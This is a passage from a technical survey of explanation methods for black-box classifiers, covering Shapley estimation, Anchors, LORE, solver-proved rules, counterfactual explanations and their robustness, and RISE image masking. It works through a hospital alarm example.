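The linear model must exactly match the classifier's output when all features are present and when none are. If the fit includes every subset, the model's coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples subsets, favouring very small and very large ones.

The alarm's shares against the all-zero baseline are the same as LIME's coefficients when LIME keeps each feature with probability 0.5. They match here because the alarm has no interactions among three features. If a score were 1 when three features were all present and 0 otherwise, each feature would have a Shapley share of 1/3 but a LIME coefficient of 1/4.

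*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how Kernel SHAP samples. Its method, Leverage SHAP, first picks a subset size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. Musco and Witter tested it on eight datasets with tree-based models, for which a separate algorithm can compute exact shares from the trees. Leverage SHAP had roughly half the squared error of the optimised version of Kernel SHAP in the standard software. On the dataset with the largest errors, using ten subsets per feature, the average error relative to the size of the shares was 0.118 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Doubling the number of random samples usually halves the squared error, so Leverage SHAP needs about half as many queries as the optimised version for the same accuracy.

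Musco and Witter also prove that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, a number of subsets roughly proportional to m × log m is enough to find a line that fits almost as well as the one based on all the subsets. The accuracy of the shares then depends on how well any line can fit, so the shares are less certain when features interact strongly. Later work established guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.

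Pairing contributed more than the new sampling rule. In Leverage SHAP, using each subset together with its complement cut the error by a factor of about four or more. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains part of this improvement by proving that paired sampling in Kernel SHAP accounts for all interactions between two features without extra computation. The paper also adds selected larger interactions to the regression, which improves the estimates further. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) gives a more general explanation. It splits v into a part that changes sign when a subset is swapped for its complement and a part that stays the same. Only the first part affects the shares, and pairing separates the two.

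These improvements reduce sampling error only. A perfect estimate against the patient population would still give the scanner 0.09.

### Independent or conditional filling-in

Averaging over the whole population ignores what the known features imply about the others. Lundberg and Lee actually define SHAP values by averaging only over records that share the known values:

v(S) = average of b over patients who match the case on S

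They then suggest assuming that features are independent, which turns this into the simpler average over everyone. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as in the original hospital, but can differ greatly when they aren't.

Return to the hospital that gives portable scans to half of its low-oxygen patients and to nobody else, where the formulas with 0.3 (O × S) and with 0.3 S agree on every real patient. For the 75-year-old with all three features, the shares are:

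| Filling-in | Scanner term in the formula | Low oxygen | Over 70 | Portable scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3 (O × S) | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Independent | 0.3 S | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | either | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Conditional filling-in makes the scanner look more important than oxygen, because every patient who had a portable scan also had low oxygen. It also gives the same shares for both formulas, since it uses the classifier's output only on combinations of features that occur in real patients. Independent filling-in gives the two formulas different shares, but only because it uses combinations that never occur at the hospital.

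Conditional filling-in can give a share even to a feature that the classifier doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional filling-in gave it a share because it is correlated with some of the inputs. Critics regard this as a defect, but it can be useful because it may reveal that a model relies indirectly on a characteristic that its developers deliberately left out.

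Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend independent filling-in, which is "true to the model". They tested this on a logistic model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's features to the average, one after another, starting with the largest share. The predicted risk of default fell much faster in the order given by the independent shares. That result was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model on the log-odds scale

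independent share = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

which is exactly how much setting the feature to its average changes the output.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" favours conditional filling-in, which it calls being "true to the data", for a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. In its simulation, the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the fitted model was of a type that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional shares found more of the 40 than ranking them by independent shares. Switching to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes also improved the independent ranking, so the biologist could change the model instead of the explanation.

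*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes practical drawbacks of both options. Conditional filling-in requires another model of how the features are related, and independent filling-in can produce unrealistic inputs, as shuffling does. The independent version is generally better for an operator who wants to know what the alarm responds to, because a conditional share can show that the scanner is informative about a patient's score without showing whether the alarm uses it.

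### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one can't safely infer from a positive share that raising the feature would raise the score, or from a share of zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on survival.

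The theorems cover any attribution method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the case's score minus the average score over the baseline. *Linearity* means that when the score is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the score's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

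For a score that is a sum of curves h₁, h₂ and so on, the two properties together force

attribution of feature j = hⱼ(case's value) − average of hⱼ over the baseline

The formula does not use the slope of the curve at the case being explained. Suppose patients' oxygen readings are spread evenly between 70 and 100, and one patient has a reading of 85. One classifier's score is 0.01 × (100 − reading), which falls as oxygen rises. A second classifier's score is 0.01 × (reading − 70), which rises with oxygen, and a third's is always 0.15. All three give this patient a score of 0.15, which is also their average score across patients, so the reading's share is zero in each.

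The share can also change when the classifier's behaviour near the patient does not. Suppose the first classifier keeps its line for readings between 80 and 90, near the patient's, but returns 0.45 for all others. Its average rises to 0.35 and the share falls to −0.20. The core of the proof is that adjusting a curve far from the case can produce any share for any behaviour close to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test. A user has two rival descriptions of how the output responds to a feature near the case, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and must choose between them from the attributions alone. *Specificity* is the chance that the user keeps the first description when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance that they reject it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable classifier that fits the description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for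 each, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1. The theorem says that no way of reading the attributions does better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question, and that the classifier comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and standard attribution methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover the example alarm, whose features have only two values, though the researchers expect a similar proof to work for features with more than a few values.

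### How far the theorems reach

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out attributions working well on the classifiers people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. That figure requires a further condition that they don't state, such as a baseline that averages zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline point at 0.87, which their statement allows, the sign would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

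Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular records on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three of small images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and methods based on the output's slope at the test case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

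The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feature was a single pixel and few people would ask about one. The tabular result is stronger, since these were ordinary networks whose behaviour on distant inputs had not been designed to defeat the method. It also fits the theory, because the tests concerned small changes to one case, while SHAP compares that case with a whole population.

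If switching a feature on never lowers the classifier's score, as in the alarm, then that feature can't get a negative independent share when it is on. Operators who know this about a classifier can rely on the sign of the share, but its size can still be wrong, as it is for the scanner.

As a remedy, the researchers propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the classifier about that. To find out whether a feature matters near a case, the investigator tries random values in the relevant range and checks whether the output changes. If the output can't change too abruptly, enough queries will detect any effect of a given size, and the test never flags a feature that has no effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. One additional query is enough for the alarm's scanner, but for ten pixels of a possible watermark,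 the researchers calculate that about 20,000 queries give more than a 90% chance of detecting a change in output of over 1%.

### Irrelevant features with large shares

Another objection concerns features that cannot affect the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They look for classifiers in which irrelevant features receive larger shares than relevant ones.

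*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. The case to explain has both features at 1, and the baseline weights all four combinations equally.

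With nothing known, the average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature raises it by 0.25, to 1. If the second feature is already known, the average is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it by 0.25, to 1. These two changes cancel, so the first feature's share is zero even though it completely determines the output. Learning the second feature raises the average by 0.5 when it comes first and doesn't change it when it comes second, so its share is the mean of the two, 0.25.

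The 2024 article gives a similar case of a college that predicts how many activities its students will join. It predicts one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status gets a share of zero, home location gets 0.08 and subject gets −0.5. If only the predictions for non-honours arts students change, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, honours status ranks first with a share of 0.28. Those students affect the shares only because they are part of the baseline.

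Milder versions of the problem are very common. More than 99% of the non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features have at least one of the faults on Marques-Silva and Huang's list, though none has the complete reversal seen in the college example. The alarm also has one of these faults. For a 75-year-old with normal oxygen and a portable scan, dividing the label (1 for an alarm, 0 for silence) among the features, with the patient population as the baseline, gives −0.18 to oxygen and 0.02 each to age and the scanner, even though neither age nor the scanner could make the alarm sound for this patient.

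Those two small shares reflect the fact that, among patients in general, being over 70 or having a portable scan makes an alarm more likely. A natural reply to the critics is therefore that Shapley shares and relevance measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not an error. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reject this reply because they think a measure of importance should not give zero to a crucial feature while giving the largest share to a useless one. The reply seems right about the mathematics, since the shares are exactly what the chosen game implies, but the critics are right about the usual interpretation, because someone who reads "0" as "had no influence on this prediction" will be misled.

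The critics also report that, on larger classifiers, scores from tools such as SHAP have almost no correlation with exactly computed scores. This is hard to reconcile with the small errors that Musco and Witter report. The choice of baseline may explain the discrepancy. The critics' exact calculations weight all possible inputs equally, while the software normally fills in omitted features from data, so the two sets of scores may have measured different things.

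Létoffé and colleagues now propose keeping Shapley's rule but replacing the game. Their new v depends on whether the known features settle the prediction instead of on the average output. In the simplest version, a subset is worth 1 if it settles the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first feature in their two-feature example then gets all the credit. For the alarm's original patient, oxygen gets 2/3, and age and the scanner get 1/6 each, because low oxygen sets off the alarm only in combination with at least one of the others. For the silent patient, oxygen gets 1 and the others get 0.

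*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from research on database queries, suggests a wider family of Shapley-based measures that would answer the same objection. It also points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so neither these measures nor any other score that reliably separates relevant features from irrelevant ones can be computed efficiently in general.

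## Rules that fix a decision and changes that reverse it

Shapley shares divide up a score, but an operator may have simpler questions, such as what was enough to set off the alarm for this patient and what would have prevented it. A *sufficient rule* is a condition on some features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, either always or with a stated probability. A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

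For the 75-year-old with low oxygen and a portable scan, who scores 0.9, two rules are each enough to fix the classifier's decision without exception. "Low oxygen and over 70" covers 8% of the hospital's patients, and "low oxygen and portable scanner" covers 10%. An operator who sees only the first rule doesn't learn that the type of scanner can affect the decision.

### Anchors

LIME's developers also designed a method that finds sufficient rules from queries alone. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Anchors* (2018), a reader of a LIME explanation can't tell which other cases it applies to. If "not" counts in favour of a film review containing "not bad", the reader may expect it to do the same in "not good". A rule applies only where all its conditions hold. Two numbers describe it:

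precision = share of altered copies satisfying the rule that get the same label as the case

coverage = share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule

An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and whose precision is at least τ, which the researchers set to 0.95. The algorithm looks for the anchor with the highest coverage:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every copy satisfies.
2. It makes candidates by adding one condition that is true of the case.
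3. It queries the classifier on copies that satisfy each candidate. Most queries go to the candidate with the best estimated precision and its strongest rival, until the best ones are clear to within a tolerance of 0.1.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends them in the same way.
5. If a candidate's precision might lie on either side of τ, it continues sampling until a confidence bound settles the matter.

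For the 75-year-old, with copies drawn from the patient population, the candidates are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14% | 100% |
| over 70 | 20% | 40% |
| portable scanner | 20% | 50% |
| low oxygen | 70% | 20% |
| over 70 and portable scanner | 20% | 20% |
| low oxygen and over 70 | 100% | 8% |
| low oxygen and portable scanner | 100% | 10% |

Anchors should return the last rule because it has higher coverage. If the hospital used portable scanners for only 30% of patients, that rule would cover 6%, and Anchors would return the age rule instead, even though the classifier had not changed. If 95% of scans were portable, "low oxygen" alone would have a precision of 97% and qualify as an anchor, so the explanation would include neither age nor the scanner.

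Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three sets of personal records with three types of classifier. On new records, the anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but their coverage was only 1.1% to 28.6%. Applying LIME's linear models to every new record gave a precision of 65.7% to 81.0%. When the researchers used the test data to restrict LIME to its most confident predictions and match the anchors' precision, neither method had consistently higher coverage. A real user couldn't make that adjustment.

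They also asked 26 students to predict a classifier's output and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. After one explanation of an income classifier, students with anchors were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68.3% of the time for students with LIME. The students with anchors attempted 43% of cases, against 89% for those with LIME, and took less than half as long over each. After a second explanation, 87.4% of their predictions were right, slightly below LIME's 89.9%.

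Anchors works badly for borderline predictions. For one person with a 57% predicted chance of a high salary, the anchor needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. The software can also include irrelevant features in its anchors. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that the word "indie" appeared in some anchors for a text classifier that did not use it. An exhaustive search provably avoids this error, so the paper attributes it to the software's shortcuts.

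### LORE

LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations) produces a rule and counterfactuals together. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, breed the altered copies with a genetic algorithm instead of drawing them at random. The algorithm starts with identical copies of the case. In each of ten generations it selects the fittest copies, swaps feature values between some pairs and randomly replaces other values. The fitness of a copy z is

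fitness(z) = [1 if z has the required label] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

where d is the distance from the case x, on a scale from 0 to 1. One run requires the case's own label and a second run requires the opposite label, so the combined copies lie close to the case on both sides of the decision boundary.

LORE then fits a decision tree to about 1,000 of these copies. The path the case follows through the tree gives the rule. For the counterfactuals, LORE takes the paths that end in the opposite label and keeps those on which the case fails the fewest conditions. In one example, a lender refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is "aged 25 or under, a clerk, and income at most 900", and the counterfactuals are an income above 900 or a different job.

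For the 75-year-old, the rule would combine low oxygen with either age or the scanner, depending on which the tree tested second. In both cases, the only counterfactual would be "normal oxygen", because the other way to avoid an alert requires changing both age and the scanner.

LORE's trees had an average fidelity of 0.993 on the copies used to fit them, across three datasets and several types of classifier. But when the researchers made the smallest change that satisfied a counterfactual rule, the classifier gave the label the tree predicted only 58.8% of the time. The changed record lies right next to the tree's boundary, so a small error in the boundary's position is enough to make the counterfactual fail. Submitting each counterfactual to the classifier before showing it to anyone would catch these failures and require one query each.

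### Rules proved by a logic solver

Sampling can miss an exception to a rule. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features that provably fixes the decision. As long as those features keep the case's values, no permitted values of the other features change the label. A logic solver proves this by showing that no counterexample exists. The solver needs the classifier's internals, such as its trees or weights, in a form it can reason about. Someone with only query access could run the solver on a surrogate model, but the guarantee would not necessarily hold for the original, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME*.

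The simplest procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it allows a counterexample. The features still fixed at the end form a *minimal* explanation, meaning that freeing any one of them would allow a counterexample. This explanation may be larger than the *minimum* explanation, which has the fewest features possible.

The explanation an operator sees can depend on the order in which the solver tests features. For the 75-year-old, a solver that frees the scanner first finds no counterexample. It then has to keep age and oxygen, which gives "low oxygen and over 70". If it frees age first, it gets "low oxygen and portable scanner". Age and scanner can each vary alone without changing the decision, but not both together, so a solver can't test features separately and free all those that pass.

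These proofs are computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. FAME speeds them up by calculating an upper limit on how much a group of features could affect the output, so it can often free many features at once. In the table, VERIX+ is the previous leading method, and the networks recognise handwritten digits or road signs.

| Network | VERIX+: pixels kept | VERIX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds |
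|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on small colour photographs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead starts from a much smaller version of the network and refines it until the proof holds for the original.

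FAME's guarantees hold only if each free pixel changes by at most 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for road signs. A list of 225 pixels that fix the answer under such small changes is useful to an engineer studying robustness, but it would tell an operator little about why the network classified an image as a 7.

Solvers can also check rules found by sampling. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a truly sufficient anchor should qualify as an abductive explanation. Most anchors fail this check. In tests on boosted trees (classifiers that add up many small trees), *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) found exceptions to 80.5–99.7% of anchors on four datasets and 3.0% on a fifth.

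This test is stricter than the Anchors standard, because a single exception among all possible inputs fails a rule, whereas Anchors allows exceptions in 5% of the sampled copies. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that anchors lacked precision even when it was measured as a percentage, and that they often included features outside the path the case took through the tree.

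### Choosing among true explanations

The methods choose between the alarm's two rules by coverage, by the order of questions in a tree or by the order of testing. None of these criteria depends on what the operator already knows. Most clinicians would expect low oxygen and old age to matter, so they would learn more from the scanner rule.

The choice of which rule to show also leaves room for abuse. A vendor who wanted the alarm to look sensible could always show the age rule for patients over 70. Nothing the vendor said would be false, and no fidelity test would expose the omission. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading surrogates relied on correlated features, but a vendor could mislead in this way even if the features were independent.

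The simplest remedy is to show all the minimal rules if there are only a few. If there are many, it is better to check whether any of them includes a feature that should not matter, which is the relevance test that Marques-Silva and Huang use. An investigator who can only query the classifier can look for such a feature by changing it while also varying the others. For example, switching the scanner leaves the label unchanged for the 75-year-old but changes it for an otherwise identical 50-year-old.

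A sufficient rule also gives no information about cases outside it. The rule "low oxygen and over 70" doesn't imply that the alarm stays silent for younger patients, although a hurried reader may assume it does.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that people could use without understanding a classifier's internal logic, partly with European data protection law in mind. To find one, they look for an input x′ that is close to the original x and has a score close to a target y′:

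minimise over x′: λ × (b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

They raise the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance they suggest is

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies widely between people. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone.

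The choice of distance can determine whether the advice makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for one student changed a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the weighted distance, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

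The researchers searched by following the slope of the network's output, which requires access to the network's internals. Growing-spheres search needs only the classifier's labels. It draws random points at increasing distances from the case until one gets the other label. That point usually differs from the case in every numerical feature, so the investigator has to undo the unnecessary changes.

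The alarm is small enough to try every change to the 75-year-old's record:

| Change | New score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or under | 0.8 | sounds |
| fixed scanner | 0.6 | sounds |
| normal oxygen | 0.2 | silent |
| 70 or under and fixed scanner | 0.5 | silent |

The suggested distance divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for oxygen, because 80% of patients have normal oxygen, and zero for age, because 60% are 70 or under. A common fix is to divide by the standard deviation instead. Changing oxygen then gives a distance of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, while changing age and scanner together gives 2.04 + 2 = 4.04. The smallest change that reverses the decision is therefore to normal oxygen, which again omits the scanner. For a 50-year-old with low oxygen and a portable scan, the smallest change is to the fixed scanner, at a distance of 2.

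A change that leaves even one sufficient rule intact can't reverse the decision, so a reversing change has to break them all. For the 75-year-old, changing oxygen to normal breaks both rules. Changing age breaks one and changing the scanner breaks the other, so neither change alone reverses the decision.

### Plausible, varied and possible changes

Researchers also search for a nearby input with a different label when they make *adversarial examples*, images with barely visible alterations that a classifier gets wrong. Wachter and colleagues therefore argue that a counterfactual should be realistic as well as close. They also recommend offering several different counterfactuals, since a single one may depend on something the person can't change. A varied set for the 75-year-old would include one that changes both age and scanner, which would reveal the scanner's role.

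LORE's developers add that some small changes are impossible to carry out. A 26-year-old is closer to "25 or under" than to "over 30", but cannot become younger. Bodria and colleagues list methods that address these demands separately. DICE searches for a varied set of counterfactuals, and FACE searches for one that the person can reach through a series of realistic intermediate cases.

These requirements can conflict. If the hospital can change only the scanner, the 75-year-old has no counterfactual. A method should report this so that the operator knows the alarm doesn't depend on the scanner for this patient.

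### When the classifier changes

A counterfactual may stop working before anyone can act on it. If the hospital lowers the alarm's threshold from 0.55 to 0.45, fixing the scanner no longer silences the alarm for the 50-year-old, who would score 0.5, but normal oxygen still does, with a score of 0.1. The smallest change is fragile because it moves the score only just past the threshold.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals still reverse a decision after the model changes. They generated counterfactuals for small neural networks on four datasets, then tested them on networks altered in eight ways, such as retraining on new data or using a different architecture. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in typical deviations.

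| Method | Survival across the four datasets | Distance on credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52–68% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training record with the wanted label | 82–95% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 59–96% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97–99% | 0.92 |
| RobX, standard | about 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 1.37 |

RobX queries the current classifier at random points around a proposed counterfactual and computes the average probability of the wanted label minus its standard deviation. If the result is too low, it moves the proposal towards a training record that passes the test. It needs some training records but no access to the classifier's internals. This reliability requires larger changes. On the credit data, they were more than twice as large as those from the method of Wachter and colleagues.

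Formal guarantees offered less protection than their wording suggests. APΔS certifies a counterfactual against small random shifts in the network's weights. At least 94% of its counterfactuals survived those shifts, but on breast cancer data only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. The small shifts changed 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled dataset changed 4.9%. The benchmark didn't include features that people can't change, so these figures may overstate how many robust options real applicants have.

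Even without retraining, a lender may have several equally accurate models that disagree about an applicant. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for the manageable change that gives the highest minimum score across the models. A change that all the models accept may be too difficult or not exist, and success can fall substantially as the models become more diverse. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires only that a chosen share of plausible retrained models accept the change.

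### Changing the output without changing the outcome

Repeating the 50-year-old's scan on the fixed scanner would silence the alarm, but the patient's oxygen would still be low and they would need a doctor just as much. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe recommending such changes as recommending that people fool the predictor. Their alternative replaces the condition that a counterfactual has to meet:

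counterfactual: the cheapest change after which the classifier accepts the person

improvement-focused advice: the cheapest action after which the person is truly qualified, with at least a chosen probability

Advice that changes only the output can also stop working as people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Rejected applicants could be told to post more often, which software can do for them. Once enough people do this, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may no longer use it. A master's degree is more likely to remain a sign of skill because studying for one teaches the skill.

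In a simulation based on college grades, retraining the classifier cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice by nearly 80%, but didn't change the rate for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers deliberately made the superficial changes easier, so the simulation shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails.

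Real improvements don't always solve the problem either. In one constructed case, applicants with no degree and no GitHub activity mostly lack a trait that matters for the job. If they all get degrees, the average ability of degree holders falls. Once these applicants make up 20% of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub activity.

Advice meant to improve the real outcome also requires knowing what causes that outcome. Querying the classifier can show that low oxygen and a portable scanner together set off the alarm, but not which of them makes a patient ill.

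## Probing image classifiers, text classifiers and language models

The example alarm has three features, each of which a nurse would recognise. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and a patient's notes may run to hundreds of words. Before using any of the earlier methods on such inputs, the investigator has to decide what counts as one part and what should replace a removed part. Language models add another difficulty because many return text without a score.

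### Units that people can recognise

Image classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Changing one pixel rarely affects the output, and 50,176 attributions are too many for a person to read. LIME therefore uses *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Twenty patches allow about a million combinations of present and absent, few enough to sample usefully. But the software draws the patches by colour, so they may not match the features the classifier responds to. If one patch of a chest X-ray contains both the edge of a lung and a mark left by the scanner, the explanation can't show which of them affected the output.

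Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and different models split the same word differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, note that Llama-2-7B breaks "Elements" in two while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole, so they use words when comparing models. Longer texts contain too many words to use as units. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use sentences because they consider a sentence the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, which gives 32,768 possible subsets. Sentence-level scores are less detailed, though. If a nurse writes "low oxygen, portable scan" as one sentence, its score can't show which half mattered.

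### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided superpixels by hiding random, soft-edged regions of the picture. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256, blending neighbouring values so that the mask has no sharp edges.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, so that the cells fall in different places each time.
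4. Multiply the picture by the mask, which darkens it wherever the mask is close to 0, and record the classifier's score for the label in question.

After N masks, each pixel gets

importance = sum over masks of (score × mask value at the pixel) ÷ (N × average mask value)

This is roughly the average score of the masked pictures in which the pixel was visible. The coarse grid limits the number of patterns to 2⁴⁹, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ if every pixel varied separately. It also avoids speckled pictures, since small scattered changes can change a network's score a lot.

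The alarm's 75-year-old patient with low oxygen and a portable scan can be treated as a picture with three cells, one for each feature. If each feature is visible half the time, the average score is 0.70 when oxygen is visible, 0.50 when the scanner is and 0.475 when age is. A fourth feature that the alarm ignored would get 0.425, the average over all masks, so a RISE value is meaningful only relative to that average. Subtracting 0.425 leaves 0.275, 0.075 and 0.05, exactly half of LIME's coefficients for this patient when LIME keeps each feature half the time. RISE therefore has the same wide neighbourhood as LIME, and describes the classifier's behaviour on pictures with about half their content missing.

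Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. They scored the resulting maps in two ways. Deletion removes pixels from the most important to the least and averages the label's probability along the way. Insertion does the same while adding pixels in that order to a blurred picture. A better map has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
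|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding grey square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's internals) | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column, a striking result in 2018 for a method that used only the classifier's output scores. But LIME had 1,000 queries per picture, a quarter or an eighth as many as RISE, so the table doesn't show which method uses queries more efficiently. RISE's maps could also be noisy, particularly for pictures with objects of different sizes.

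The maps helped find mistakes. ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep, though they didn't check.

### What fills the gap

Covering part of an image with a patch also adds content, because no colour represents "nothing here". On a chest X-ray, air looks black and fluid looks pale, so a black patch can look like air and a pale patch like fluid. A classifier's score may change because the patch hid something or because it looks like a finding itself, and the query's result doesn't show which.

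Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. If an oval region of a picture appears on a plain canvas, a classifier may label it "balloon" because of the outline. Blurring avoids the outline, but it may not hide anything, since a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. They used constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion, partly because blur gave every method a higher insertion score.

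The material used to cover parts of an input can also affect which explanation method does best in a comparison. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, covered the pixels that each explanation ranked lowest and counted how often the classifier's label stayed the same. On handwritten digits, their own method was among the best when the covering was grey or white, but did badly when it was black.

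Text has no neutral filler either. Deleting "not" from "not bad" produces a fluent review with the opposite meaning. Some language models are trained with a special mask token that represents an unknown word. A model trained without that token may treat it as a typing error or as a sign of testing. Realistic replacements, such as the inpainted patches and rewritten sentences described earlier, avoid the odd appearance, but their content depends on what is probable under the generating model. An investigator can at least repeat the analysis with two or three fillers and discard any part of the input whose measured importance depends on the filler.

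### ABELE

Guidotti and colleagues' method, ABELE, generates whole new pictures that resemble the original, rather than hiding parts of it. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. The encoder reduces each picture to a few numbers, called latent features (4 for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs), and the decoder turns such numbers back into a picture. A third network, the discriminator, rejects combinations of numbers that don't look like the encoding of a real picture.

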